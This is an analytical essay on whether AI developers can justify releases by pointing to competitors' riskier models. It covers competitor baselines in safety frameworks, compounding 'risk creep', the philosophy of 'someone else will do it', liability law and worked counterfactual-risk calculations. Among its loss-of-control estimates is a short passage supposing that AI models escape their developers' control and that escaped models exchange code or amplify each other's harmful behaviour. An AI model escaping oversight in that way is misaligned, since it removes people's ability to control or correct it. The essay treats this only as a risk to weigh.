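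Nobody has shown that developers who hold back always lose the race. Several people building these systems put the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent or more. Anyone who agrees, and who thinks catastrophe would be far worse than winning would be good, should want all developers to stop together, even for selfish reasons. Whether to stop alone is a harder question, which depends on how much danger one more developer adds.

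## Does a small addition to existing risk excuse a developer?

A developer that can't show that its rivals would act only in its absence can still argue that someone has already released a dangerous model, so one more makes little difference. It is then measuring marginal risk with a competitor's model as the baseline. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a brief for the Centre for the Governance of AI, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) looked at the thirteen organisations that had published a safety framework by October 2025. At least six of them referred to this baseline, openly or by implication: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

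The argument for a competitor baseline starts from the burden safeguards place on legitimate users. Suppose a company's model refuses questions about dangerous viruses, and vaccine researchers lose days of work as a result. If anyone planning an attack can get the same answers that afternoon from a rival's unfiltered model, the refusals protect nobody, and dropping them would leave the world slightly better off.

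A fixed standard has its own problems. In *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum warned that a developer holding itself to the risk levels of an earlier year, such as 2023, could fall behind rivals with weaker safeguards. The Forum is an industry body whose members were the same six companies, but that doesn't make its warning wrong. The world's dangers also change for reasons unrelated to AI, so a fixed standard slowly goes out of date.

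Comparisons are also easier to make than absolute estimates, because there is no record of AI catastrophes from which to calculate their frequency. *MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) recommends comparison for organisations that want to replace an existing process with an AI system. Often nobody knows how many mistakes the old process made, but testers can still find out whether the new one is riskier. Because the old process stops, this comparison also shows whether the total risk rises or falls. If an insurer replaces its claims department with a more accurate AI system, the number of mistakes falls. But when a second developer releases a dangerous model, the first developer's model stays on the market, so the total risk can rise even if the new model is no worse than the old one.

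Other industries use comparisons more strictly. European transport regulation has a principle called GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good", under which a new system must be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. A railway therefore has to match good practice, which is a higher standard than an AI company meets by matching a reckless competitor. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) also gives examples of absolute limits, which don't depend on how safe competitors are. American aviation guidance allows failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing no more than once in a billion flight hours. The British nuclear regulator treats a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year as unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable.

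Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to relax its safety rules because a rival had killed more passengers. The analogy is a little unfair to AI companies. A careful airline's checks still protect its passengers when a rival is dangerous, but an unfiltered AI model can make another model's filters pointless, because the attacker chooses which one to use.

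### What a company would have to establish

To lower its safeguards on these grounds, a company has to show that the rival's model is dangerously capable, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that lowering its own would not meaningfully raise the total risk. Williams and colleagues note that the companies' frameworks don't explain how the companies would show any of this.

Developers find it hard to judge even their own models' capabilities. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stricter protections because it had not yet determined whether the model needed them. A company judging a rival's model may have little more than press releases and the rival's own test results, which can overstate the model's abilities, as DeepSeek's did for V4 Pro. A competitor that trusted those results could have wrongly concluded that a dangerous ability was already widely available.

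A rival's safeguards are even harder to judge, because the rival may keep them secret for security reasons, and testing its model from outside doesn't reveal everything it did before release. Two companies may also use quite different methods that work equally well. According to Williams and colleagues, companies seem to lack rigorous ways of measuring even their own safeguards.

If a company overrates a rival's abilities or underrates its safeguards, relaxing its own safeguards will look more acceptable. A company under commercial pressure already wants that conclusion, so it is unlikely to check carefully for either mistake. The uncertainties also compound. If the company is 80 per cent sure of each of the three things it has to establish, and its mistakes are independent, it should be only 51 per cent sure of all three (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8).

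These difficulties shrink when the competitor publishes its model's weights, since anyone can then test the model. Companies have also occasionally tested each other's models. A competitor baseline is therefore easiest to defend when the competitor's model is open-weight and independent testers have examined it.

Even if a company knew everything about the rival's model, it would have to predict what attackers will do. Williams and colleagues consider a terrorist who wants help with a biological weapon and two equally capable models, one of which already has weak safeguards. Weakening the other model's safeguards leaves the risk of misuse unchanged only if attackers know about the less protected model, can switch to it easily and gain nothing from using both. They question whether attackers would always know about that model or find switching easy, and they think it unlikely that using both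 would bring no benefit.

Suppose 100 people try to plan an attack with a famous chatbot. Forty have never heard of a rival's unfiltered model, and ten have heard of it but can't get it to run. The chatbot's filter stops those 50, while the other 50 use the rival's model instead. If the company drops its filter because the rival's model is already available, it gives 50 attackers help they would not otherwise have had. A more popular chatbot is likely to have more such users.

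Switching may be especially difficult when the alternative is a large open-weight model. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out that running and retraining the largest ones takes a lot of computing power and expertise, so the danger comes mainly from well-resourced attackers. But they warn that one skilled team can remove a model's safeguards and republish the modified version for everyone else. A company's claim that amateurs can't use a rival's model could therefore stop being true within a couple of months.

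An attacker may also do better with two models than with either alone if, for example, one is good at planning experiments and the other at writing software. Once the second company drops its filter, the attacker can use each model for the task it does well.

All these conditions still hold in some cases. If the information is on the first page of a web search, refusing to repeat it achieves very little. Tse and colleagues, who work at the Chinese AI safety organisation Concordia AI and the developer Z.AI, say an open model adds minimal risk if it only repeats what is already cheap and accessible elsewhere. They recommend lighter checks for models well behind the best closed ones. This would suit Z.AI, since Chinese open-weight models usually trail the frontier. A more serious problem is that filters restrict access to a closed model's dangerous abilities. An open model that matches those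 abilities makes them accessible for the first time, so it has to be compared with what attackers can already use, not with what exists.

### Harms that grow with every deployment

When the argument about attackers holds, it is because an attacker needs only one model. Accidents are different. A chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice harms its own users, even if a worse chatbot exists elsewhere.

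Suppose, as an invented example, that weak safeguards lead to one serious injury a year for every million users. A careless company with 10 million users then causes 10 injuries a year. If a company with 200 million users relaxes its safeguards to match, it adds 200 more, raising the total from 10 to 210. Yet it is no worse than its competitor by the usual measure, injuries per user. Williams and colleagues expect the same pattern for AI's effects on mental health and for cases in which a chatbot assists a suicide attempt.

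The risk of losing control also grows with the number of systems. If one risky model has a 1 per cent chance of escaping its developer's control, the chance that at least one of two such models escapes is 1.99 per cent, assuming their failures are independent. Williams and colleagues add that escaped models might exchange code or amplify each other's harmful behaviour, which would more than double the danger, though nobody has evidence on how likely such interactions are.

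A company that wants to describe its loss-of-control risk as marginal also has unusually few baselines to choose from. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes a way to estimate misuse risk that starts with historical records of how often such attacks happen without AI's help. It notes that loss of control has no such baseline. Nobody can lose control of an AI in a world without AI, so compared with that world all of the risk is added, and it can look small only when compared with the risk from other AI systems.

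### Ten acceptable steps

Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, separate two baselines that companies tend to conflate. A pre-AI baseline is a world without modern AI systems, such as one with only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available, so it rises each time somebody releases a more dangerous model.

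Suppose the chance of a catastrophic biological attack was 1 in 1,000 a year before modern AI. Every company follows a rule that allows it to release a model if the model raises the current risk by no more than 20 per cent. Ten releases in a row each raise it by the full 20 per cent.

| Release | Yearly risk before it | Yearly risk after it | Rise on a post-AI baseline | Rise on a pre-AI baseline |
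|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1.00 in 1,000 | 1.20 in 1,000 | 20% | 20% |
| 4th | 1.73 in 1,000 | 2.07 in 1,000 | 20% | 107% |
| 7th | 2.99 in 1,000 | 3.58 in 1,000 | 20% | 258% |
| 10th | 5.16 in 1,000 | 6.19 in 1,000 | 20% | 519% |

Nobody has broken the rule, but the risk is more than six times its original level. The tenth release alone adds 1.03 in 1,000, slightly more than the total risk before the first. Capping the risk each release adds at a fixed 0.2 in 1,000 would slow the growth, but the total would still triple. Five companies that each release a model every two months would make all ten releases in four months.

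Few people in the industry dispute this arithmetic. The Frontier Model Forum calls the problem "risk creep", and Tse and colleagues warn that small increases can compound even when each release looks acceptable. People disagree about what to do. The company making the tenth release can fairly object that if it alone holds back, the risk stays at 5.16 in 1,000 rather than returning to 1 in 1,000. A pre-AI baseline would attribute the effects of nine releases by others to that company.

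A government deciding whether AI has become too dangerous needs a risk estimate that uses a pre-AI baseline, while a company working out what its own release will change needs one that uses a post-AI baseline. It is a problem when a company uses the post-AI estimate to reassure people who asked about the pre-AI one. Alaga and Chen found that developers' policies were inconsistent about which baseline they meant. In 2025, Anthropic's policy measured a model's dangerous abilities against the world of 2023, a pre-AI baseline, but used a post-AI baseline in its exception for reckless competitors.

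Alaga and Chen recommend that developers state which baseline they use and prepare to reduce the total risk by the time it becomes unacceptable. The second recommendation is much harder to follow because no single company controls the total risk.

Standards can also slip suddenly, because once several companies compare themselves with competitors, the least careful one sets the standard for the rest. Williams and colleagues describe how this might start at Meta, which weighs benefits as well as dangers when deciding how to release models below its critical threshold. If the benefits persuade Meta to use fewer safeguards, other companies can point to Meta's model and relax their own safeguards, even though their models haven't changed. Stelling and colleagues similarly criticised Microsoft's framework for making the company's risk assessment depend on how much risk other companies will tolerate.

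OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the developer it is responding to would limit such a decline in safeguards. But the promise doesn't affect how weak that developer's safeguards can get.

### The third developer

In an online debate about marginal risk, one participant had assumed that with three to ten leading developers, each would account for roughly a third to a tenth of the danger. Another replied with a worked example in which the share is far smaller. Three developers each have an 80 per cent chance of building an AI system capable of killing everyone. Each has a 10 per cent chance of having aligned its system by then, meaning that the system reliably does what its makers intend. Whichever developer gets there first decides everybody's fate, because an aligned system would prevent later, misaligned ones from doing harm. With *n* developers,

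chance of doom = (1 − 0.2ⁿ) × 0.9

The first part is the chance that at least one developer builds such a system, and the second is the chance that the first one built is misaligned.

| Developers | Chance that someone builds it | Chance of doom | Added by the last developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 72% | 72 points |
| 2 | 96% | 86.4% | 14.4 points |
| 3 | 99.2% | 89.28% | 2.88 points |

The third developer can truthfully say that its own departure would lower the danger by only 2.88 percentage points, but so can the other two, because all three are in the same position. If all three stopped, the whole danger of 89.28 points would disappear. Their separate contributions add up to only 8.64 points, so no developer counts the remaining 80-plus points as its own.

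With eight billion people alive, an added 2.88 percentage points of risk amounts to about 230 million deaths on average, which is not small either. It looks small only beside a much larger danger, and any one contribution looks smaller as that danger grows. Being "small" is therefore a poor test for a safety policy, because the test becomes easier to pass as the situation becomes more dangerous.

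When the risks are small, other developers' risks barely reduce the amount that one more developer adds. If each of three developers independently has a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk is 2.97 per cent, and the third developer adds 0.98 percentage points, about 33 per cent of the total. A company can therefore call its share of the total negligible only if it thinks disaster is already likely or that its competitors are far more dangerous.

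The example assumes, among other things, that developers succeed or fail independently at building a system. Real developers use similar methods, so the same obstacle might stop all of them or none. In that case, the chance of doom would be 72 per cent however many developers there were, and a second or third would add nothing. Whether they also succeed or fail together at alignment makes no difference here, because only the first system counts. If an aligned system could not hold back the others, however, each developer would pose its own 72 per cent chance of disaster. With independent failures, the total for three would then be 97.8 per cent, and the third would add 5.6 percentage points. If their systems were instead all aligned or all misaligned, the total would return to the original example's 89.28 per cent, and the third developer would add 2.88 points.

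Correlation between the flaws in different developers' systems therefore tends to support a developer's argument that it adds little risk. It also weakens the argument that a developer is better than its rivals, because if the same flaw would ruin everyone's system, the careful company's system has it too. A company can't rely fully on both arguments.

The example also assumes that all three developers are equally careful. Amodei rejects the picture of building AI as rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, because developers can change the odds by how they work. To allow for this, suppose that two developers still have a 10 per cent chance of alignment, the third has a better one, and each is equally likely to finish first. The third developer's entry then leaves the world no worse off if its own chance is at least about 19 per cent, nearly twice its rivals'. If its chance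 is 50 per cent, its entry cuts the danger from 86.4 per cent to about 76 per cent. Anthropic is betting on a reduction like this. But a developer that is only slightly more careful than the others still increases the danger by joining them.

Finally, in this example the third developer's arrival is assumed not to affect how the other two behave. If it made everyone hurry, so that each developer's chance of alignment fell from 10 to 8 per cent, an equally careful third developer would add almost 5 percentage points to the risk instead of 2.88.

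### George takes the job

Suppose a developer honestly and correctly claims that if it refuses, somebody else will do the same work with less care. Philosophers have argued for half a century about whether that would excuse the developer.

Bernard Williams set out the problem in Smart and Williams's *Utilitarianism for and against* (1973). In his example, George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find work. His health is poor, his wife has to support the family, and the strain is hurting their small children. An older colleague can get him a well-paid job at a laboratory that researches chemical and biological warfare, which George opposes. The colleague points out that the laboratory will continue even if George refuses, and that the job would go to another chemist who has no such scruples and would probably push the research along faster.

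George's case removes most of the factual doubts about the claim that "someone worse will" do the work. There is only one vacancy, so George would take the other chemist's place, and the reader knows that the other chemist is keener. Utilitarians judge an act by how much well-being results from it, so they seem bound to tell George to take the job, because his family would be better off and the weapons would arrive later.

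Bernard Williams objected to how utilitarians reach that answer as much as to the answer itself. To them, only the amount of research done matters, and it makes no difference in itself that George would be the one doing it. Williams thought that people have a special responsibility for what they do themselves, which they don't have for what they fail to stop others doing. George has built his life partly around opposing such weapons. If he must drop that commitment whenever another person's plans make it inconvenient, he hardly has it. Williams called this demand an attack on George's integrity.

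Some utilitarians try to avoid the conclusion that George should take the job by appealing to remote effects. The God and the Good Life course page *Bernard Williams, “Against Utilitarianism”* lists effects such as his guilt and the example he would set. Bernard Williams thought these too weak to settle the matter. If taking the job is right, George's guilt is a mistake that he should try to get over. Also, hardly anyone may hear of his example. The second point is much less true of an AI company, since its competitors and regulators study its policy changes.

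The appeal to integrity fits a company less well because a company has no conscience to violate, though its employees do. But special responsibility doesn't depend on having a conscience. Most people would hold a firm more responsible for poison it sold than for poison it failed to stop a competitor from selling, even if the customers would have bought it either way.

In his 1975 essay "It makes no difference whether or not I do it", Jonathan Glover observed that most people are reluctant to take the argument "if I don't do it, someone else will" very seriously. But the argument is very hard to answer, especially for anyone who judges acts mainly or entirely by their consequences.

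Glover's best-known example concerns contributions too small to notice. A hundred bandits raid a village where a hundred people are eating lunch, and each bandit plainly harms somebody by stealing one person's bowl of a hundred beans. The next week, some of them have moral doubts, so each bandit instead takes one bean from every bowl. The villagers go just as hungry, but no single bandit has made a difference that any villager could notice. Glover's reply was a principle of divisibility, under which people whose small acts together do a noticeable harm are each responsible for a share of it, even if nobody could detect that share.

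The ten model releases resemble the second raid, with each company taking one bean from everybody. Glover allowed that some harms have an absolute threshold. In an election, for example, one more vote for a candidate who is already winning changes nothing. The third developer's contribution is more like a bean than a surplus vote, because it raises the probability of extinction by 2.88 points. A developer might object that extinction has an absolute threshold, since people can die only once, but before the event there is only a probability, which each release can raise.

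Glover also worried about what happens when the excuse becomes popular. According to the lecture notes in Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021), people would rationalise terrible behaviour by arguing that it makes no difference. One response is to keep the idea "esoteric", known only to a few people who would use it properly. AI companies can't do that, because they have written the exception into public policies that their competitors can read and copy.

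### When courts drop "but for"

Defendants have long argued that the harm would have happened anyway. Courts usually decide whether someone caused an injury by asking whether it would have happened "but for" that person's conduct. If a driver runs a red light and a bridge collapses on the car behind, the driver is not liable for the collapse, because it would have happened anyway.

The "but for" test fails when several parties each do enough, or nearly enough, to cause the harm. Williams and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI imagine a worker who is exposed to asbestos at five mines, each run by a different company. Exposure at any two is enough to cause mesothelioma, a deadly cancer. Each company can correctly say that he would have fallen ill even if it had protected him, because he would still have been exposed at the other four mines. At least four of the five companies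 would have had to protect him to prevent the illness. Under a strict "but for" test, he would have no claim against any of them.

Courts in some jurisdictions reject that result and would hold each company liable. In a 1920 Minnesota case, for example, a fire started by a railway engine merged with another fire and burned down a man's property. The railway argued that the other fire would have destroyed it anyway. The court upheld a rule that made the railway liable if its fire was a substantial factor in the damage. Real asbestos cases often raise a somewhat different problem. In *Fairchild*, a 2002 House of Lords case, the workers could not prove whose asbestos had made them ill, and the judges held the employers liable because each had increased the risk.

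If three AI developers' models together enabled one disaster, each developer might make the same argument as the mining companies. Williams and colleagues think liability is a real possibility in principle, but they leave a full legal analysis to others. They add that a company that installs a safeguard and later weakens it to match a competitor would struggle to argue that the harm was unforeseeable, because the company itself had foreseen it. The threat of a lawsuit is no use against outcomes so bad that no court would remain to hear the case.

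### The consequentialist reply

A consequentialist, who judges acts by their results, can accept all these rulings and still tell George to take the job. Courts decide who should pay after a harm, and dropping the "but for" test has good consequences there because a rule that let every contributor escape would encourage more harm. George, however, is deciding what to do beforehand. If he refuses and the keener chemist's weapons kill more people, those people could reasonably complain that George put his own integrity ahead of their lives. Nikhil Venkatesh's *Utilitarianism and the Social Nature of Persons* defends utilitarianism against the integrity objection and two others from Bernard Williams's essay.

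This reply is strongest when the careful party would change the result. In the example of the third developer with a 50 per cent chance of alignment, staying out would raise the chance of everyone's death by about 10 percentage points. It would be odd to call staying out the responsible choice merely because two other companies would then be to blame.

But a consequentialist has to consider more than the comparison that favours the developer. The calculation must also include the rivals who hurry and the competitors who copy the excuse, as well as Glover's view that refusing to go along with others makes it easier for the next person to refuse. It must include other options too. George might take the job and work slowly, or persuade the keener chemist to turn it down as well. A developer that believes it adds 2.88 points to an 86.4 per cent chance of disaster could remove those points by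 leaving. On its own figures, even a 1 in 25 chance of persuading all three rivals to stop would do more good than leaving.

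## How can the harm of holding back be estimated?

Anyone can try to estimate counterfactual harm for a particular decision, such as whether a company should release a new model in March. The numbers will be rough, but even a rough calculation shows which inputs the decision depends on.

The analyst first describes what would happen if the company released the model and what would happen if it held back, in enough detail that someone could later identify the errors. "The company releases the model in March" is specific enough, but "the company holds back" is too vague because it omits how long the company would wait, what it would do in the meantime and whether it would tell its rivals. The analyst should also include at least one other option, such as releasing the model only to vetted users or offering to wait if its rivals wait too.

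Each part is then estimated separately, preferably by people who don't know what total would justify the release. Every figure should be a range with a date. Chen and colleagues recommend reporting the result against each baseline the evaluator has declared and recording which assumptions each measure needs and whether they held. The analyst also writes down in advance what would change the answer, for example "if the rival postpones its launch past June, we wait".

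### A worked example

The numbers here are invented, and they measure risk in percentage points of the chance of a catastrophe. A company's new model would add *D* = 2 points directly, through misuse and accidents. Releasing it would add another *A* = 0.5 points by speeding up rivals. A careless rival may release a similar model, which would add *R* = 4 points. Let *q* be the increase in the chance of the rival's release that the company's restraint would cause. Holding back is worse only if

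*q* × *R* > *D* + *A*

The left side is the risk restraint adds through the rival, and the right side is the risk it avoids. With these numbers, *q* × 4 must exceed 2.5, so *q* must exceed 62.5 per cent.

If holding back raises the rival's chance of releasing by 80 percentage points, it adds 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 points of risk and avoids 2.5, a net increase of 0.7 points. If it raises the rival's chance by only 30 percentage points, it adds 1.2 points of risk and still avoids 2.5, a net decrease of 1.3 points. The rival's model is twice as dangerous as the company's in both cases, so showing that the rival's model is worse isn't enough to establish whether holding back raises or lowers the risk.

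Even when *q* is 80 per cent, releasing the model to everyone may not be the best choice. Suppose a release to vetted users would add 0.6 points directly and 0.3 by speeding up rivals, and would raise the rival's chance by 30 points compared with a full release.

| Option | Company's own model | Speeding up rivals | Rival's extra chance × 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release to everyone | 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 2.5 |
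| Hold back | 0 | 0 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Release to vetted users | 0.6 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 2.1 |

A company that compared only the first two rows would choose the full release and miss the safest option.

### Five per cent or ninety-five?

The most common mistake is to use the wrong probability for *q*. Suppose the company's analysts conclude that the rival is 95 per cent likely to release its model if the company holds back. They multiply 0.95 by 4 to get 3.8 points of added risk, and report that holding back is clearly worse. But the rival may be 90 per cent likely to release its model anyway. Holding back then raises that chance by 5 points, from 90 to 95, so *q* is 5 per cent. Holding back therefore adds 0.2 points of risk rather than 3.8, and avoids 2.5.

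People make this mistake because they picture the rival releasing its model if the company holds back, and forget that the rival would probably release it even if the company deployed. The remedy is to estimate the chance of the rival's release in each case and take the difference.

The subtraction also limits how large *q* can be, because a rival that is 90 per cent likely to act anyway can become at most 10 points more likely to act. In this example, *q* can exceed 62.5 per cent only if the rival would otherwise be less than 37.5 per cent likely to release its model. On these numbers, a company that insists its rival will release its model regardless is therefore giving a reason to hold back.

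The inequality leaves out a good deal. It treats risks as if they simply add up, which is nearly right when they are small. It has one rival and one release by each side, and it ignores both the timing and the benefits of the models. It also assumes that the rival's model is equally dangerous in both futures, which is the most doubtful simplification. If the company holds back, its customers may move to the rival, whose careless model then reaches more people, or the rival may gain a lead that it can abuse. (A comfortable lead could also make the rival less hurried and more careful.)

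To allow for this, the analyst needs the rival's chance of releasing and the danger of its release in each future. Write *p*₁ and *R*₁ for the future in which the company holds back, and *p*₀ and *R*₀ for the one in which it goes ahead. Holding back is worse if

*p*₁ × *R*₁ − *p*₀ × *R*₀ > *D* + *A*

Suppose the chances are 95 and 90 per cent as before, but the rival's extra users raise the danger of its model from 4 points to 5. The left side is then 4.75 − 3.6 = 1.15 points, nearly six times the earlier 0.2 but still less than half of 2.5. The danger would have to rise to about 6.4 points before holding back became worse. This version of the calculation applies to Scott Bessent's fear of a Chinese lead. Anyone who shares that fear should estimate how much more harm the rival would do with the lead, since whether the rival will act matters much less.

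If the company's release would make the rival cut its own testing short, the analyst can count that in *A* or in *R*₀. Counting it in both would exaggerate the case for restraint.

The same calculation can use ranges. Suppose *q* could be 10, 30 or 80 per cent, *R* could be 2, 4 or 8 points, and *D* + *A* could be 1.5, 2.5 or 5, all equally likely. Holding back is worse in seven of the 27 combinations. Six of those seven have *q* at 80 per cent, so the analyst should investigate *q* next. On average, holding back adds about 1.9 points and avoids 3. A Monte Carlo simulation repeats the calculation with thousands of random draws.

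This calculation assumes that the inputs vary independently, but a reckless rival might be both quicker to exploit the company's absence and more dangerous when it does. If the lowest *q* always goes with the lowest *R*, the middle with the middle and the highest with the highest, the average risk from holding back rises from 1.9 points to 2.6, though none of the ranges has changed. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to overlook such dependencies.

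### Waiting for safer cars

Researchers have fully calculated the harm of delaying self-driving cars. In 2017, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, estimated how many people would die if regulators kept the cars off the market until they were nearly perfect. Their problem was easier than an AI company's because the alternative to a self-driving car is a human driver, and the government counts human drivers' crashes every year.

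*RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) describes a model whose inputs include how widely automated vehicles spread, how they affect demand for travel, how safe they are at first and later, and whether owners can upgrade them. The researchers ran the model for 500 possible futures. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) compares two policies in detail.

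| | Launch early | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at launch, compared with human drivers | 10% safer | Nearly perfect |
| Nearly perfect (about 90% safer) by | 2035 | 2040 |
| Cars drive 80% of all miles after | 40 years | 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

Waiting would lead to an estimated 520,000 additional deaths, or 26,000 for each year of delay. Launching early saved more lives over the long term in every scenario examined, and over the short term in most of them.

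From 2040 on, the cars are about equally safe under both policies. Launching early saves more lives mainly because the cars have had 20 more years to spread, so the result depends on the assumption that waiting would take 20 years. Kalra and Groves assumed that the cars improve by being driven, and would therefore improve slowly if only small test fleets were on the road. Their main report, *The Enemy of Good*, says that rapid safety gains are implausible without widespread deployment.

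Recent crash data cast doubt on that. By June 2026 Waymo, Google's sister company, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, less than a ten-thousandth of what Americans drive in a year. It reports 82 per cent fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, and 95 per cent fewer with a serious injury or death. A company's own figures deserve some suspicion, but the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, found similar results. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that the cars had 81 per cent fewer injury crashes over about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. They had 68 per cent fewer crashes of any kind that a person would normally report to the police, ranging from 76 per cent fewer in Phoenix to 4 per cent more in Austin, where the sample was small.

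A small fleet therefore came close to RAND's "nearly perfect" standard years before 2035. If that was possible, waiting for much safer cars would have taken far less than 20 years, and far fewer people would have died because of the delay than the model estimated. The data support starting with a small service in a few cities and expanding it as the evidence comes in, which neither scenario in the table included. They don't support keeping the cars off the road altogether, since Waymo learned partly by carrying passengers. Kalra also thought the right answer probably lay between the two policies, because a backlash after one bad crash could halt the whole industry.

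The crash data have their own gaps:

- **Deaths.** At the national rate, human drivers would cause roughly three deaths over Waymo's total distance. That is too few for a reliable comparison, so Waymo doesn't report deaths separately, although deaths are what RAND's model predicts.
- **Empty cars.** A robotaxi on its way to a customer has nobody inside to hurt. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, compared fairly serious crashes and found that 28 per cent of driverless ones injured somebody, against 66 per cent of those with human drivers. For driverless cars with people in them the share was 44 per cent, so empty cars explain about 42 per cent of the gap. This concerns how bad the crashes are, not how often they happen. Waymo also points out that crashes in which an airbag went off, which don't depend on passengers, fell by 82 per cent too.
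- **Other companies.** Only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, so nobody can calculate a crash rate for the rest.

Waymo cites RAND's study as a reason not to wait, though Waymo's own record weakens the assumption behind the study's most striking number. Waymo also misstates when added driving would outweigh the benefit of replacing human drivers. Its service would increase injury crashes if more than 82 per cent of its miles came from trips that nobody would otherwise have driven, however little total driving grew. That is unlikely for a taxi service, but it differs from Waymo's claim that total driving would have to grow by over 80 per cent before the service increased the number of crashes.

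When the study came out, Kalra's husband was president of Nuro, a self-driving start-up. RAND disclosed this and said he had no influence on the study. It also published an interactive version of the model, so a reader who suspects bias can change the inputs.

### Waiting for superintelligence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has applied the same kind of reasoning to superintelligence. Other writers compare building it to Russian roulette. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares it to risky surgery for a fatal illness, since 170,000 people already die every day. In his simplest model, people alive today have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence goes well, medicine keeps everyone's risk of dying as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which gives them 1,400 years. If launching it has a probability *x* of killing everyone, it lengthens the average life when

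(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any *x* below 97.1 per cent.

The result depends mostly on the figure of 1,400 years. If success meant living another 60 years instead of 40, the highest acceptable risk would be 33.3 per cent. The result also depends on counting every year of life equally, however far off it is. If people value each year 3 per cent less than the one before, the limit drops to about 44 per cent, even with 1,400 years.

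Average lifespan doesn't show how years of life are distributed among people. Bostrom notes that *x* can also stand for the share of people expected to die in the launch. Under the model, a launch that was certain to kill 97 per cent of humanity would then be justified if the other 3 per cent could live for 1,400 years, because the average would rise from 40 years to 42. Hardly anyone would accept that, so people must care about something besides average lifespan. Bostrom deliberately leaves future generations out of the paper and says that other factors would matter to an overall judgement.

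His next model asks when to launch. Let *p* be the risk of a launch today, *r* the rate at which safety work reduces it, *m*₀ the yearly death rate now (1 in 40) and *m*₁ the rate after success (1 in 1,400). The best time to wait is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p* × (*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. Suppose the risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year. A year's wait then cuts it by 2 points. Meanwhile 2.5 per cent of people die, of whom a fifth would have died in the launch anyway, so waiting costs about 2 points as well. The two nearly balance, and the formula gives a wait of eight months. These results, with and without the 3 per cent discount, come from the tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*:

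| Risk today | Yearly fall in risk | No discount | 3% discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | Wait 8 months | Wait 2.6 years |
| 50% | None | Launch at once | Never launch |
| 50% | 1% | Launch at once | Wait 29 years |
| 50% | 10% | Wait 9.4 years | Wait 11.3 years |
| 50% | 50% | Wait 3.9 years | Wait 3.9 years |

When safety work is slow, the recommended deployment date ranges from immediately to never, depending on how heavily one prefers to discount the distant future, but this preference hardly matters when safety work is fast. Bostrom also expects safety work to go fastest just after the system exists, when researchers can study it directly, so he favours moving quickly until then and pausing briefly before full deployment.

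However, the model's death rate is too high. A constant annual rate of 1 in 40 means 200 million deaths a year among 8 billion people, but the actual toll of 170,000 a day is only 62 million a year. Real death rates are low for the young and rise with age, so a short delay causes far fewer deaths than in the model. With an annual death rate of 1 per cent, slightly above today's to allow for ageing, the eight-month wait in the first row becomes nearly nine years.

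The choice of whose survival to count matters even more. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, found that a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity as a whole, and that selfish actors should accept more risk because individuals die much sooner than species do. With Bostrom's numbers and risk falling by a tenth each year, people concerned with their own survival should launch once the risk is down to about 19 per cent. If instead only humanity's survival counts, and other dangers pose a 0.1 per cent chance of extinction each year (an invented figure), the same trade-off means waiting until the risk is below 1 per cent.

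Bostrom lists many ways a pause could backfire, including work moving to less scrupulous developers, but he doesn't estimate how likely any of them is. He says his analysis implies no particular policy. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström nevertheless reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position Häggström calls abhorrent in present circumstances.

A company could not attribute all of this harm to its own delay, because the full harm would occur only if everyone waited. If a rival would launch six months later, one company's restraint delays the cures by six months at most, even if it holds back for ten years. At 170,000 deaths a day, a six-month delay would mean up to 31 million deaths, and fewer if the cures would have taken time to reach people. The upper figure is about 0.4 per cent of the people alive. On a simple count of deaths, the delay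 would be worth it if it lowered the chance of killing everyone by more than 0.4 percentage points.

### Asking experts and building models

A company can estimate some of *D* by testing its own model, but nobody can test for *q*, so the analyst has to ask people who know the rival. In structured expert elicitation, each expert answers alone and gives a range as well as a best guess. The experts also answer practice questions whose answers the analyst knows. An expert's 90 per cent ranges should contain the true answer for about eighteen out of twenty practice questions. If they contain it for only ten, the analyst can widen that expert's other ranges or give them less weight.

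Suppose five experts put *q* at 5, 10, 10, 30 and 80 per cent. The mean is 27 per cent and the median is 10, and only one answer is above the 62.5 per cent needed in the worked example. A company that wanted to deploy could quote only the 80. Publishing all five answers prevents this, but it doesn't help if the experts all share a mistaken belief about the rival. There is also little evidence that people who do well on ordinary forecasts do well on counterfactual ones, which IARPA's FOCUS programme set out to study.

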